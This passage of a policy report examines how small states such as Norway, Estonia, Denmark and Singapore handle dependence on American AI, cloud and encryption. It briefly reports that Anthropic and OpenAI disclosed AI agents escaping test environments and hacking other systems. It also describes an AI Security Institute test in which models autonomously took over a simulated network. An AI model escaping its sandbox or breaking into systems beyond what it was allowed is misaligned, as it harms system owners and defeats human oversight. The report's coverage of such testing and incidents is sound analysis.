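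The second warning came on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use, and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace it faster. The NSA did not identify the weaknesses. It listed several widely used encryption methods to remove, none of them approved for such networks, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods.

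According to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken. He had personally recommended the American curves in October. The two judgements are compatible, because the history of the seeds rules out a planted weakness but not a weakness in the mathematics itself.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knew more than most. Its technology chief told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). When asked who had made the discovery, he referred them to the NSA.

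Norway and Sweden called for faster action the day after the NSA's announcement. Norway's National Security Authority had recommended switching to quantum-safe cryptography by 2030 and now told every organisation to start at once, according to ABC Nyheter's *NSM advarer* (2026). The authority saw no immediate threat on the information available. Sweden left its recommendations unchanged, but CERT-SE's *Uppdatering från NCSC gällande kvantsäker kryptografi* (2026) cites the warnings from the NSA and large technology companies as a reason to carry out the recommendations faster. Both agencies may also have had classified details, but their citizens had to take the advice on trust.

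Domestic experts were still useful. In *Hele Norge må bytte kryptering* (Johnsen, 2026), the Norwegian cryptographer Håvard Raddum explains that a foreign intelligence service can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. An agency should therefore first protect whatever has to stay secret longest. Health records, for example, need protection sooner than a lunch invitation. Norwegians can work out these priorities without knowing what Anthropic found.

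| Case | What a few local specialists could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| American elliptic curves | That each seed produces its curve and, since October 2026, where the seed came from | Until October 2026, whether someone had picked the seed to produce a weak curve |
| Dual_EC | That its author could have kept a secret key | Whether the NSA had kept one |
| Lattice results | The published papers and proofs | Whether somebody has a better, unpublished attack |
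| December 2026 warning | Which of their own systems use older encryption | Which methods are weak, and how weak |

An early warning counts as political shelter by the standard set earlier, because it is help before a crisis. Norway apparently gave up nothing for it, but the warning also suggests a new kind of dependence. Open cryptography works because researchers anywhere can attack a standard and publish what they find. Anthropic did so in July 2026, when its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system relied on (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). When unreleased models find weaknesses in encryption that people already use, two American companies and their government know first and decide together what everyone else may learn. This secrecy is defensible because publishing the methods would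 help attackers, but it leaves a small state less able to check for itself than it was with Dual_EC.

A small state's best protection is the ability to replace one encryption method with another quickly, because it doesn't then need to know in advance which method will fail. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls this ability the real measure of readiness. The same ability to switch lets Statistics Norway leave Google.

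### A standard that arrived with the supplier

Norwegian government websites show how a state can adopt a foreign standard without deciding to. The analyst Artem Kutovyi tested 21 of them in October and November 2026 for quantum-safe key exchange, which keeps traffic intercepted now from being decrypted later. Thirteen had it, all of them served through the American companies Fastly, Cloudflare, Microsoft or Google. None of the eight served through Norwegian networks had it. Kutovyi (2026) concludes in *Kvantesikring i staten er en bieffekt, ikke en beslutning* that the protection was a side effect of choosing a supplier.

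The pattern even appeared within a single agency. Altinn, the portal where Norwegians file official forms, had the protection because it used Cloudflare. ID-porten, the login service for Altinn and almost every other public service, was not due to get it until 2027. The websites of the parliament, the welfare agency and the business registers could not support it because they ran an older version of the internet's encryption protocol.

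On this measure, the sites that relied on American companies were safer than those Norway ran itself, but a lack of American technology explains little of the gap. OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet uses, has offered quantum-safe key exchange by default since April 2025, so many agencies needed only to update their software and turn the feature on. Kutovyi wants the state to require it in every hosting contract and publish regular measurements, both of which are cheap even for Iceland.

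### Who tests the models

Outsiders find it harder to test an AI model for dangerous abilities than to check a cipher, because the developer controls access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, mainly look for threats to national security. They examine whether a model can break into networks or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The British institute also studies whether models might escape human control.

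In December 2026 the British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on two OpenAI models. Its staff had built a simulated company network with strong defences, without planting a way in, and let each model attack it without human help. Both models took over the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result should alarm a ministry in Tallinn with a weaker network and nobody on duty at night.

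The developer and the tester's own government usually learn the details of such tests, while other states get only what the institute publishes. Published reports are free to a small state and can be very good, but the institute decides when to release them. This report appeared after OpenAI had launched both models, so a government that had adopted GPT-6 Astra in October learned of the result afterwards.

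With ordinary access to a model, small states can test some things before adopting it, such as whether a chatbot gives wrong advice about Estonian tax law. Estonia's language institute tests models already on sale, and Singapore has its own testing framework. To test a model's hacking ability properly, however, testers need a version without safeguards, and they need it before release to warn anyone in time. A developer has little reason to give such a version to dozens of small governments, each of which might leak it. This is why Singapore's officials had to ask partners about Mythos in April 2026.

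Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with enough chips can download one, remove its safeguards and test it. Testing still requires specialists, and it can start only once attackers have the model too. Several small states could share the cost of an institute, and the Nordic and Baltic countries have plans to cooperate on AI safety. A joint institute would be a more credible partner for developers than five or eight separate ones, but it could not force developers to give it access.

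### Promises to Washington and Paris

The American government has asked companies to arrange some of their own checking under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start before there is a common standard.

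Small states will benefit if an auditor finds a fault and the company repairs it for all its customers. They have no obvious way to insist on such repairs, because the companies made their promises to the American president. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has described the accord as a commitment to act in the interest of "the American people and the world". That is encouraging, but it does not give a small state such as Estonia a commitment it can enforce.

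The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is more international. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could matter more to small states than the testing, because a small administration is unlikely to discover an incident itself. But the signatories decide which incidents are serious enough to share, and the encryption weaknesses show that two of them consult Washington closely before disclosing a sensitive discovery.

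### What the EU can enforce

Unlike both sets of promises, the EU's AI Act is law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

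Malta could write the same powers into Maltese law, but it could hardly use them. If a developer earned €30 billion a year worldwide and €10 million of it in Malta, the maximum fine would be €900 million, which is what the company would earn in Malta in 90 years, so it would leave. It would be much less willing to leave a market of 450 million people. Malta also gains the help of specialists it could not hire, because its regulator can ask the Commission to investigate a model instead of examining it itself.

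This is the best support so far for the prediction that small states do better through organisations, at least on rules and testing. But Malta cannot make the Commission act. Withdrawing a model would also take it away from Maltese users, who may have no good substitute. A company can also decline to sell in the EU. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next models for text and images there because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The Act gives the EU no power to make a developer serve Europe, so it could not have restored Fable 5 in June 2026.

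The Commission has had little time to use its powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, which would leave the Commission without authority over it. If they are right, the EU can inspect a model on sale but may have little power over accidents during development.

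### Voting on the rules and taking them

Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta help make these rules, though each has a small vote. Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. Estonia counts as one government but has only about 0.3 per cent of the population, and it holds seven of the 720 seats in the European Parliament. It can rarely block anything alone, but it can join a coalition, propose wording and object before a text is final.

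Iceland and Norway can send experts to the groups that prepare EU rules, but they cannot vote on those rules. An EU law applies to them once a joint committee has added it to the EEA agreement and they have put it into national law. Each may refuse, but the EU can then suspend the related part of the agreement. Norway announced in 2011 that it would reject a directive on postal services, but its next government dropped the objection two years later.

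Norway is formally more independent than Estonia, because other governments can outvote Estonia but cannot impose a law on Norway. However, Estonia probably has more influence over the rules that both countries apply. In Krasner's terms, the EEA has protected Norway's Westphalian sovereignty better in law than in practice.

A state that stays outside loses less when companies follow European rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this "the Brussels effect" in her 2020 book of that name. If the Commission makes OpenAI repair a model and OpenAI sells the repaired version worldwide, Icelanders benefit without having voted or paid for the inspectors. But they have no say in what the Commission looks for, and it is unlikely to give priority to a fault that appears only in Icelandic.

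EU members also take turns chairing the negotiations, which can give a small state more influence than its votes would suggest. Czechia, with almost 11 million people, held the chair when EU governments agreed their joint position on the AI Act in December 2022. Sweden chaired the start of their talks with the European Parliament the following June, and Belgium held the chair when they gave final approval in May 2024. Norway and Iceland will have to apply the rules these negotiations produce, but they can't chair them while they remain outside the EU.

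## Pressure from the protector and the turn to European and Nordic-Baltic cooperation

Shelter theorists expect a small state to change or leave an arrangement when its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. For Denmark, the disadvantages have grown sharply. The United States protects it through NATO and is home to its main cloud suppliers, but since 2025 the American president has also demanded Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The demand was unrelated to software, so Denmark's digital policy since then is a fair test of the prediction. Denmark and its neighbours have also turned to the EU and each other for help, which tests the claim that organisations serve small states better than a single patron does.

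### Greenland and Danish digital policy

President Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him over the island, including Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland, but dropped the threat within days. Denmark's four-party government writes in its programme, *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen* (Statsministeriet), that Greenland has come under "unacceptable pressure" and that uncertainty about the United States, together with the Russian threat, has markedly changed the security situation.

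There is no public sign that Washington threatened Denmark's cloud services or AI models. But Exoscale, a Swiss web-hosting company, told Wired that more customers wanted to leave companies like Amazon, and that the Danish ones named Greenland as a reason. Exoscale profits from such customers, so this is weak evidence of a wider movement.

The Danish state's best-known response was also smaller than the first headlines suggested. In 2025 the digital minister, Caroline Stage, announced that her ministry would replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a free alternative. Early reports said it would give up Windows too, but the newspaper Politiken corrected this, according to Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows*. Stage said the ministry would go back to the old system for a while and look for other options if the change proved difficult (heise online's *From Word and Excel to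 LibreOffice*).

The dispute over Greenland was one motive among several. Henrik Appel Espersen, chair of Copenhagen's audit committee, mainly cited cost and Microsoft's market dominance as reasons for the city's plan to leave the company, but he also mentioned tensions with Washington, The Record reports. The dispute probably made an old complaint about licence fees more urgent.

| Danish step | Status | What it changes |
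|---|---|---|
| Digital ministry moves to LibreOffice | On trial in 2025 | Documents and spreadsheets, but not Windows |
| Copenhagen and Aarhus phase out Microsoft | Announced in 2025 | Depends on how far the cities go |
| DKK 80 million for 2026–2029 | In the 2026 Finance Act | Pays for an action plan on digital sovereignty |
| Joint public digital strategy for 2026–2029 | Agreed | Officials analyse selected authorities' technology and promote other suppliers |
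| Exit strategies and joint purchases of sovereign cloud services | Proposals in a review by the digital agency | Nothing until authorities adopt them |
| StatGPT, an AI platform for state employees | Built | American models, with a plan for losing them |

The funding is modest. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Digital sovereignty* puts it at DKK 80 million over four years, or about €2.7 million a year for a country of six million people. Estonia's school programme alone had a first-year budget of €4 million. In February 2026 the industry group DI Digital was still waiting for the action plan and called the sum far from sufficient in its *Strategisk roadmap til styrket digital suverænitet*. Danish technology companies would gain from a larger budget, but €2.7 million a year seems unlikely to pay for much beyond studies and pilot projects. The agency's own review, *Digital suverænitet*,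 also proposes joint purchases of cloud services, which would cost far more.

The most important step for AI is StatGPT, which Økonomistyrelsen, the agency that manages government finances, developed for about 60,000 state employees. Its head of new solutions, Brian Arreborg Hansen, told Computerworld's *Den danske stat har en nødplan for sin AI* (2026) that the developers had to consider what would happen if the Americans cut off access overnight. The agency wants to offer employees advanced American models without making the platform depend on them. This counts as hedging under the timing test proposed earlier, because Denmark prepared a second option while the first still worked.

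Norway has reacted similarly. After the June 2026 order, Hans Christian Holte, the director of the state body KI Norge, said it showed that Norway was vulnerable (Mehammer, 2026, *KI-stansen fra USA vekker suverenitetsdebatt*). Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *IT-ministeren* that by October the digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was promising measures to give the country more freedom of action, but that the government would go on using American technology. Private companies seem to have done less. Computerworld's *Stor kortlægning afslører* (2026) reports that far more Danish firms depend on American clouds than have a strategy for digital sovereignty.

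This mostly supports the prediction. Denmark began to leave American suppliers where switching was easy, since most officials can write a letter as well in LibreOffice as in Word. It kept American AI models, which have a larger advantage over the alternatives, and prepared for losing them. A government that weighed benefits against drawbacks would behave this way, but so would one that was stuck with its main suppliers and wanted to show voters some independence. The small budget fits the second explanation better. Danish spending after 2029, when the current funding runs out, should help show which explanation is right.

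### The prosecutor's email

Danish officials had a recent example of a customer losing an American service for political reasons. In February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The US Treasury then put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. American companies may not serve a listed person without a licence. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

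That report relied on court staff, who said Microsoft had cancelled the address. Datacenter Forum also describes the block as Microsoft's decision. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The court seems to have published no detailed account.

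The two versions agree that Khan lost his account and the court kept its service. They do not establish who closed the account or whether the court had any real choice. Microsoft's wording could mean that the company acted alone, or that the court removed Khan under pressure so that everyone else could go on working.

In either case, Microsoft's promise to contest any order to suspend its European services would not have helped Khan, because sanctions on one person do not suspend a service. A small state could therefore keep its contract while a minister or a judge lost access to her files and the ministry's AI assistant.

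In June 2025 the United States sanctioned four judges of the International Criminal Court, including Beti Hohler of Slovenia, a country of about two million people. Slovenia, an EU member, asked the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The EU had not done so by the end of the year. The statute might have helped Hohler with European banks, but it could not have exempted Microsoft's American parent company from American law.

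It emerged in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, supplied by a centre owned by the German government. Like the Danish ministry, the court began with the part that was easiest to replace.

### Conditions on chips and models

A small state might reasonably fear that Washington will make access to chips or models depend on the state's taxes, regulations or dealings with China. There is little evidence for this, except in the case of dealings with China.

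The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case because the condition, the sacrifice and the reward are all visible. In late 2023 the head of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that both governments backed, and the Emirates later got the chip exemption described earlier. Singapore's offer in November 2026 to help the United States check how companies use AI chips may be a second case, but its reward was still uncertain at the start of December.

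The United States has made threats over other countries' digital taxes and regulation, but it is not known to have cut off any country's access to technology for those reasons. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair that he would impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips and protected technology. The export threat is the most explicit link anyone in his government has made between access to chips and another country's tax policy. He does not seem to have carried it out. By late June 2026 he was threatening only tariffs over digital taxes, according to Computerworld's *Trump raser mod digital skat* (2026). Foreigners were still shut out of Fable 5 at the time, so he could have offered to restore access in return for lower taxes, but there is no sign that he did.

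Tariffs are probably a more convenient way for Washington to apply pressure than withholding AI. They bring in revenue and fall on foreign exporters as well as American buyers, whereas withholding AI costs American companies sales and gives every other customer a reason to look for a new supplier. If so, a small state that wants to tax Google should worry first about its exports. The theory of weaponised interdependence predicted that Washington would threaten another cut-off to win concessions, but there is no public case yet of it doing so to a small state over a frontier model.

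Small states have sometimes kept a disputed tax. Austria, with about nine million people, began to tax digital advertising in 2020. American trade investigators found the tax discriminatory, and in 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain settled the dispute jointly with Washington. Austria kept its tax for the time being, and negotiating alongside larger countries surely made it harder to single out. But this happened before ministries relied on American models, so it is weak evidence of how Austria would behave now. Governments also bargain in private, and one that quietly drops a planned tax leaves no evidence of pressure.

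### The Nordic-Baltic statement and Norway's plan

On 6 November 2026, nearly five months after the June order, the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty in Copenhagen. Their council has members from the five Nordic countries, Åland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the three Baltic states (Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Nordic Council of Ministers for Digitalisation (MR-Digital)*). The ministers agreed that the region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), they identified buying cloud connectivity and protecting undersea cables as areas for closer cooperation. The article mentions no budget, deadline or penalty, so the statement seems to commit the ministers to little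 more than working together.

Micaelsen announced at the same meeting that Norway would make the safety of the most advanced AI models its main priority when it chairs the cooperation in 2027. Norway will follow up the September call for international control of AI by its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb (Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026)). A chair can put a subject on the agenda and ask officials to prepare proposals, but cannot make other members spend money. No member hosts a frontier developer, so the group's influence over safety will depend on persuading foreign companies and governments.

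Norway is at least preparing. A week after the Copenhagen meeting, its digital ministry appointed an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests (*Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

Declarations by these ministers have led to practical work before. Exactly a year earlier, in Tampere, they had promised to promote digital identity wallets, which let people prove who they are with a phone (Nordic Council of Ministers' *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation* (2025)). Computer Weekly reports that a joint project on the wallets was on course to begin testing in April. But EU law required member states to offer such wallets by the end of 2026, whereas no law obliges governments to reduce their dependence on American clouds.

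The region's most concrete scheme, the Nordic-Baltic Cybersecurity Consortium, is more modest still. It will run from 2026 to 2029 with about €14 million, or roughly €500,000 a year for each of its seven members. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence lists them as Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Finland. Each country will put the threats it detects on a shared platform. If analysts in Vilnius identify the address an intruder is using, colleagues in Reykjavík can block it before the intruder gets there. This is the kind of shelter the theorists describe, because Iceland could never collect so much information alone and the help arrives before the crisis. The EU funds the consortium through its Digital Europe Programme, and Iceland benefits without being an EU member.

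The Nordic and Baltic countries have about 34 million people, slightly fewer than Poland. Together they are a more attractive customer than Estonia alone, but still a small one. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (2026), Nina Teigland of the Norwegian Language Council writes that technology giants regard the Nordic region as a relatively small market and do not always share its interests. She wants the region's new AI centre and language-model network to help it develop its own models.

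The group is also less united than its statements suggest. In October 2026 Greenland, which wants equal standing, warned that it might have to reconsider taking part in the Nordic Council of Ministers unless the members reformed the Helsinki Treaty, the agreement that governs Nordic cooperation (All Things Nordic, *Greenland’s Warning Tests Nordic Unity as Leaders Target Big Tech*, 2026). Losing Greenland would be awkward for the group, because Washington's treatment of Greenland did most to bring the other members together. In the same week Nordic leaders agreed without much difficulty on a manifesto to protect children online and coordinate tougher rules for large technology companies (Lahti, *Nordic countries unite to protect children from tech giants*, 2026), but it is harder to agree on who should pay to replace those companies' products.

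### The EU agency's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the best case for the view that an organisation can obtain what its small members could not. By early June 2026, Anthropic had decided to admit the agency to the programme for its most capable cyber model. On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)).

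That was a hundred days after Anthropic announced the expansion of its programme on 2 June. The American ban accounted for 18 of those days, and another 72 passed after it ended, while Brussels negotiated with the company. Three months is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. ENISA had some protection in the meantime because OpenAI, which is also American, had already given it access to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

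Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta benefit indirectly from this access because ENISA can warn them of flaws it finds. But Regnier spoke only of the agency, so the three states' own defenders presumably still need Anthropic's permission to use the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute had used Anthropic's models months earlier. A close ally with good testers therefore did better than an organisation of 27 states. This only partly counts against the prediction, because Britain is not small and had something to offer in return. For a country like Malta, the realistic alternative to ENISA's slow access was probably no access.

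### Shared European computing

The EU also pays for computers that its members could not afford alone. Chatham House puts the EU's investment in AI computing at €20 billion, about 5 per cent of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate, their data-centre project. Both figures are planned spending. The €20 billion comes to about €44 for each of the EU's 450 million people, which would make Malta's share around €25 million. That would buy about 800 chips at the €30,000 each assumed earlier, with nothing left for a building or electricity.

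Sharing lets a small state use a much larger machine. Estonia and Iceland belong to the group of countries behind LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland with nearly 12,000 AI chips. A researcher in Tartu applies for time, sends her job over the network and waits for the result. This suits research and the training of modest models, but is much less suitable for a ministry's daily assistant, because an official who wants a paragraph shortened can't wait for other jobs to finish.

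LUMI's users still depend on American technology. AMD designed the supercomputer's chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it, both American companies. If the United States restricted exports, Europe would need permission to replace the machine. European governments also rent most of their ordinary cloud computing from American companies, and Chatham House expects that dependence to continue.

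Members do not benefit equally. In January 2026 Sweden added SEK 600 million, roughly €55 million, to support Swedish participants in the EU's digital programme, according to Vinnova's *Sweden steps up European effort on AI, cybersecurity and digitalisation* (2026). The programme often pays only part of a project's cost, so a country that can cover the rest can take part more easily. A poorer or smaller member may struggle to use funding nominally open to all.

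Larger members also have companies to protect. EU governments give nearly all their public cloud contracts to suppliers from their own country, according to Computerworld's *EU-lande giver næsten alle offentlige cloud-kontrakter til leverandører fra deres eget land* (2026), which warns of serious consequences for Europe as a whole. A French contract for a French supplier helps Estonia only if that supplier grows strong enough to compete for Estonian contracts. If every government buys from domestic suppliers, no European company gets large enough to rival Amazon.

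This may be why small, trading states want European sovereignty to remain "open". All 27 EU members signed the *Declaration on Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently in the digital world without undue reliance on outsiders. MLex's *Digital sovereignty declaration signed by all EU member states* (2025) notes that it has no legal force. Ministers of the D9+, a group of digitally advanced members that includes Estonia, Denmark and Luxembourg, repeated the phrase "in an open manner" in their declaration (2026) four days before the June order. A strict preference for European products would raise costs for small members and send most of the new business to companies in larger ones.

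Leaving American clouds altogether would cost Europe up to hundreds of billions of euros, according to a report that Computerworld's *Amerikanske cloud-giganter advarer* (2026) attributes to the American cloud companies. The companies have an interest in exaggerating, but even a tenth of that sum could exceed the EU's entire €20 billion for AI computing.

Joint purchasing is a cheaper way to start. In the EuropAI project, several governments plan to buy, test and share European generative AI for public administration (NL Digital Government). A small administration that takes part can use another country's contract terms and test results instead of producing its own. This would ease its shortage of specialists even if the products were mediocre.

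| Arrangement | What it commits anyone to do | What a new American order could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic-Baltic statement | Cooperate more closely on cloud purchases and cables | Any American service the members use |
| Norway's 2027 chairmanship | Give frontier AI safety priority for a year | Access to the models under discussion |
| Nordic-Baltic Cybersecurity Consortium | Share threat data until 2029 | American tools the analysts use, but not the sharing itself |
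| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic supplies one agency | The access |
| Shared supercomputers | Members pay for machines and divide the time | New chips and spare parts, but not installed machines |

These arrangements protect small members fairly well against ignorance and high costs, but poorly against a cut-off. None of them would have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. They could shorten the next emergency if they give small states tested alternatives and shared contracts beforehand, but most of that work has barely begun.

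### Singapore without a union

Singapore belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which, unlike the EU, cannot fine OpenAI or order it to repair a model. ASEAN's members decide by consensus, and its guide to AI governance is voluntary.

The American chip rule of November 2026 gave Singapore and three other ASEAN members a common complaint, but they also compete for the same data centres, so each would gain from an exemption that the others lacked. Singapore's prime minister made his offer to Washington for Singapore alone. He made it within days, whereas the Nordic and Baltic ministers took nearly five months to respond to the June order with a general statement. A single government can act faster than a group, and Singapore's is unusually capable.

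For decades Singapore has prospered by being useful to both great powers. American companies are its largest foreign investors, and American ships and aircraft use its bases under an agreement that runs until 2035. China is its largest partner in goods trade. Singapore takes the same approach to AI. It works with Amazon, which provides cloud credits to help businesses adopt AI, and since 2025 one version of its regional language model, SEA-LION, has been built on a model from China's Alibaba.

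The chip rule shows how this position can become a liability, since a country with fewer Chinese customers would have aroused less suspicion in Washington. To get an exemption, Singapore may have to watch Chinese companies on America's behalf, and it would lose some of China's goodwill by doing so. Estonia doesn't have to balance the two powers because it sided with the United States long ago.

Formal agreements with Washington have not given Singapore much security. The two countries have had a free-trade agreement since 2004, but in April 2025 the United States imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Singaporean goods. The EU, despite its greater weight, accepted a higher rate of 15 per cent that July. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because the United States has a goods trade deficit with the EU and a surplus with Singapore. Still, collective bargaining does not guarantee better terms.

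Singapore has no union like the EU to rely on, and it makes up for this partly with its own money. In 2024 it promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry, or about €110 per person. That is two and a half times the EU's €44, although Singapore's figure includes training and support for companies as well as computing. Few small states could copy this. Iceland or Malta could match the spending per person and still have too little for a serious computing centre, so they need partners more than Singapore does.

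Estonia is better placed than Singapore for rules, threat warnings and shared computers, and even Iceland, which is outside the EU, gets a good part of this. The third prediction holds for those functions. It has little support for the supply of models and chips, since no European or Nordic body has obtained an American promise to keep supplying either. If a Singaporean ministry and an Estonian one both lose an American model, each will have to fall back on whatever it can run without US permission.

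## Domestic and open-weight models as substitutes for shelter

In the 1980s the political scientist Peter Katzenstein described how small European countries such as Austria and Switzerland coped with shocks from world markets. They could not prevent the shocks, so their governments, employers and unions agreed on how to share the losses and help the people who suffered most. Thorhallsson contrasts this domestic buffer with external shelter and doubts that a buffer alone is enough for a small state. Iceland is evidence for his view, since by 2008 its banks had grown far too large for the government to rescue.

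A government can buy a frontier AI model from abroad and keep a simpler one at home for when the foreign one is unavailable. In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) compares sovereignty to insurance against an unlikely but damaging event. On this view, a government has to decide how much domestic capacity to pay for, and for which uses.

### The parts of a buffer

Katzenstein and Thorhallsson were not writing about AI, so this list of what an AI buffer needs is inferred from their idea. A ministry would need a stored model, computers to run it, staff who understand it, and practice in switching to it, each of which is nearly useless without the others.

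A large open-weight model is easy to store, but running it takes a cluster of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 38 chips. At the €30,000 a chip assumed earlier, one working copy needs about €1.1 million in chips, plus electricity, networking and extra memory for each conversation. A ministry with thousands of officials would need several copies.

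To avoid wasting money on idle chips, a small state could lend them to its universities in normal times, on condition that the government can take them back within hours. Chatham House describes Britain's plan for AI computing as having three tiers: machines the state owns or allocates, private machines inside the country, and machines abroad. A small state could use the same tiers to decide in advance which work to move to domestic machines first.

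Staff and practice cost less than chips but take longer to acquire. Officials write their instructions, and programmers their software, to suit one model. A replacement might write dates in a format that the tax office's software rejects. A ministry can find such problems in advance only by running real tasks through the replacement. Tauno Otto, one of the professors TalTech interviewed, recommends "digital twins", detailed simulations on which Estonia could rehearse cyberattacks and continuity plans without risking real services. His colleague Rain Ottis thinks any AI meant for a crisis must first be proven in exercises.

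García-Herrero and Dutta want groups of countries to share a fallback with enough computing power to take over critical work and keep testing and running models through a disruption. They claim only that this would make dependence reversible, not that it would end it. A country with a fallback could bargain over the terms of its return to the foreign service instead of having to accept whatever it was offered.

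### National models in Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland, with about nine million people, has trained its own model, Apertus. Two universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, publishes the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude. The initiative says Apertus is competitive with the best open models of the same size. This is a modest claim, because the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 43 times as many.

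*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year and found some practical uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Downloads reflect curiosity as well as use, so the practical uses are more informative. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has an adapted version for in-house translation. By October 2026 the model had also become much better at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The Romansh umbrella organisation says its own translation system contributed to this, according to *Lia Rumantscha* in the Swiss media magazine Persönlich. Romansh has only some tens of thousands of speakers, far fewer than Estonian.

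Singapore relies more on adapting existing models than on training its own. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEA-LION used Meta's Llama as its base before switching to Alibaba's Qwen. The expensive general training therefore happened in China, and Singapore added knowledge of Southeast Asian languages. The switch shows that a national project can replace its foreign base when a better one appears. In July 2026, Singapore's health ministry launched a medical model called SIMFONI, according to *Health ministry unveils homegrown AI model built for patients* (Singapore Business Review, 2026).

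None of these models could replace a frontier model across a whole government. They are specialised, and a small state can justify them where foreign developers neglect its languages, laws or patients. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This argument applies at least as well to small states, as long as they still have access to a frontier model they can adapt.

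| | National model | Hosted open-weight model | Frontier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Apertus, SEA-LION | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Parameters | 70 billion (larger Apertus) | 3 trillion and 1.1 trillion | Secret |
| Progress Index score, December 2026 | Not in Raschka's comparison | 337 and 323 | 368 |
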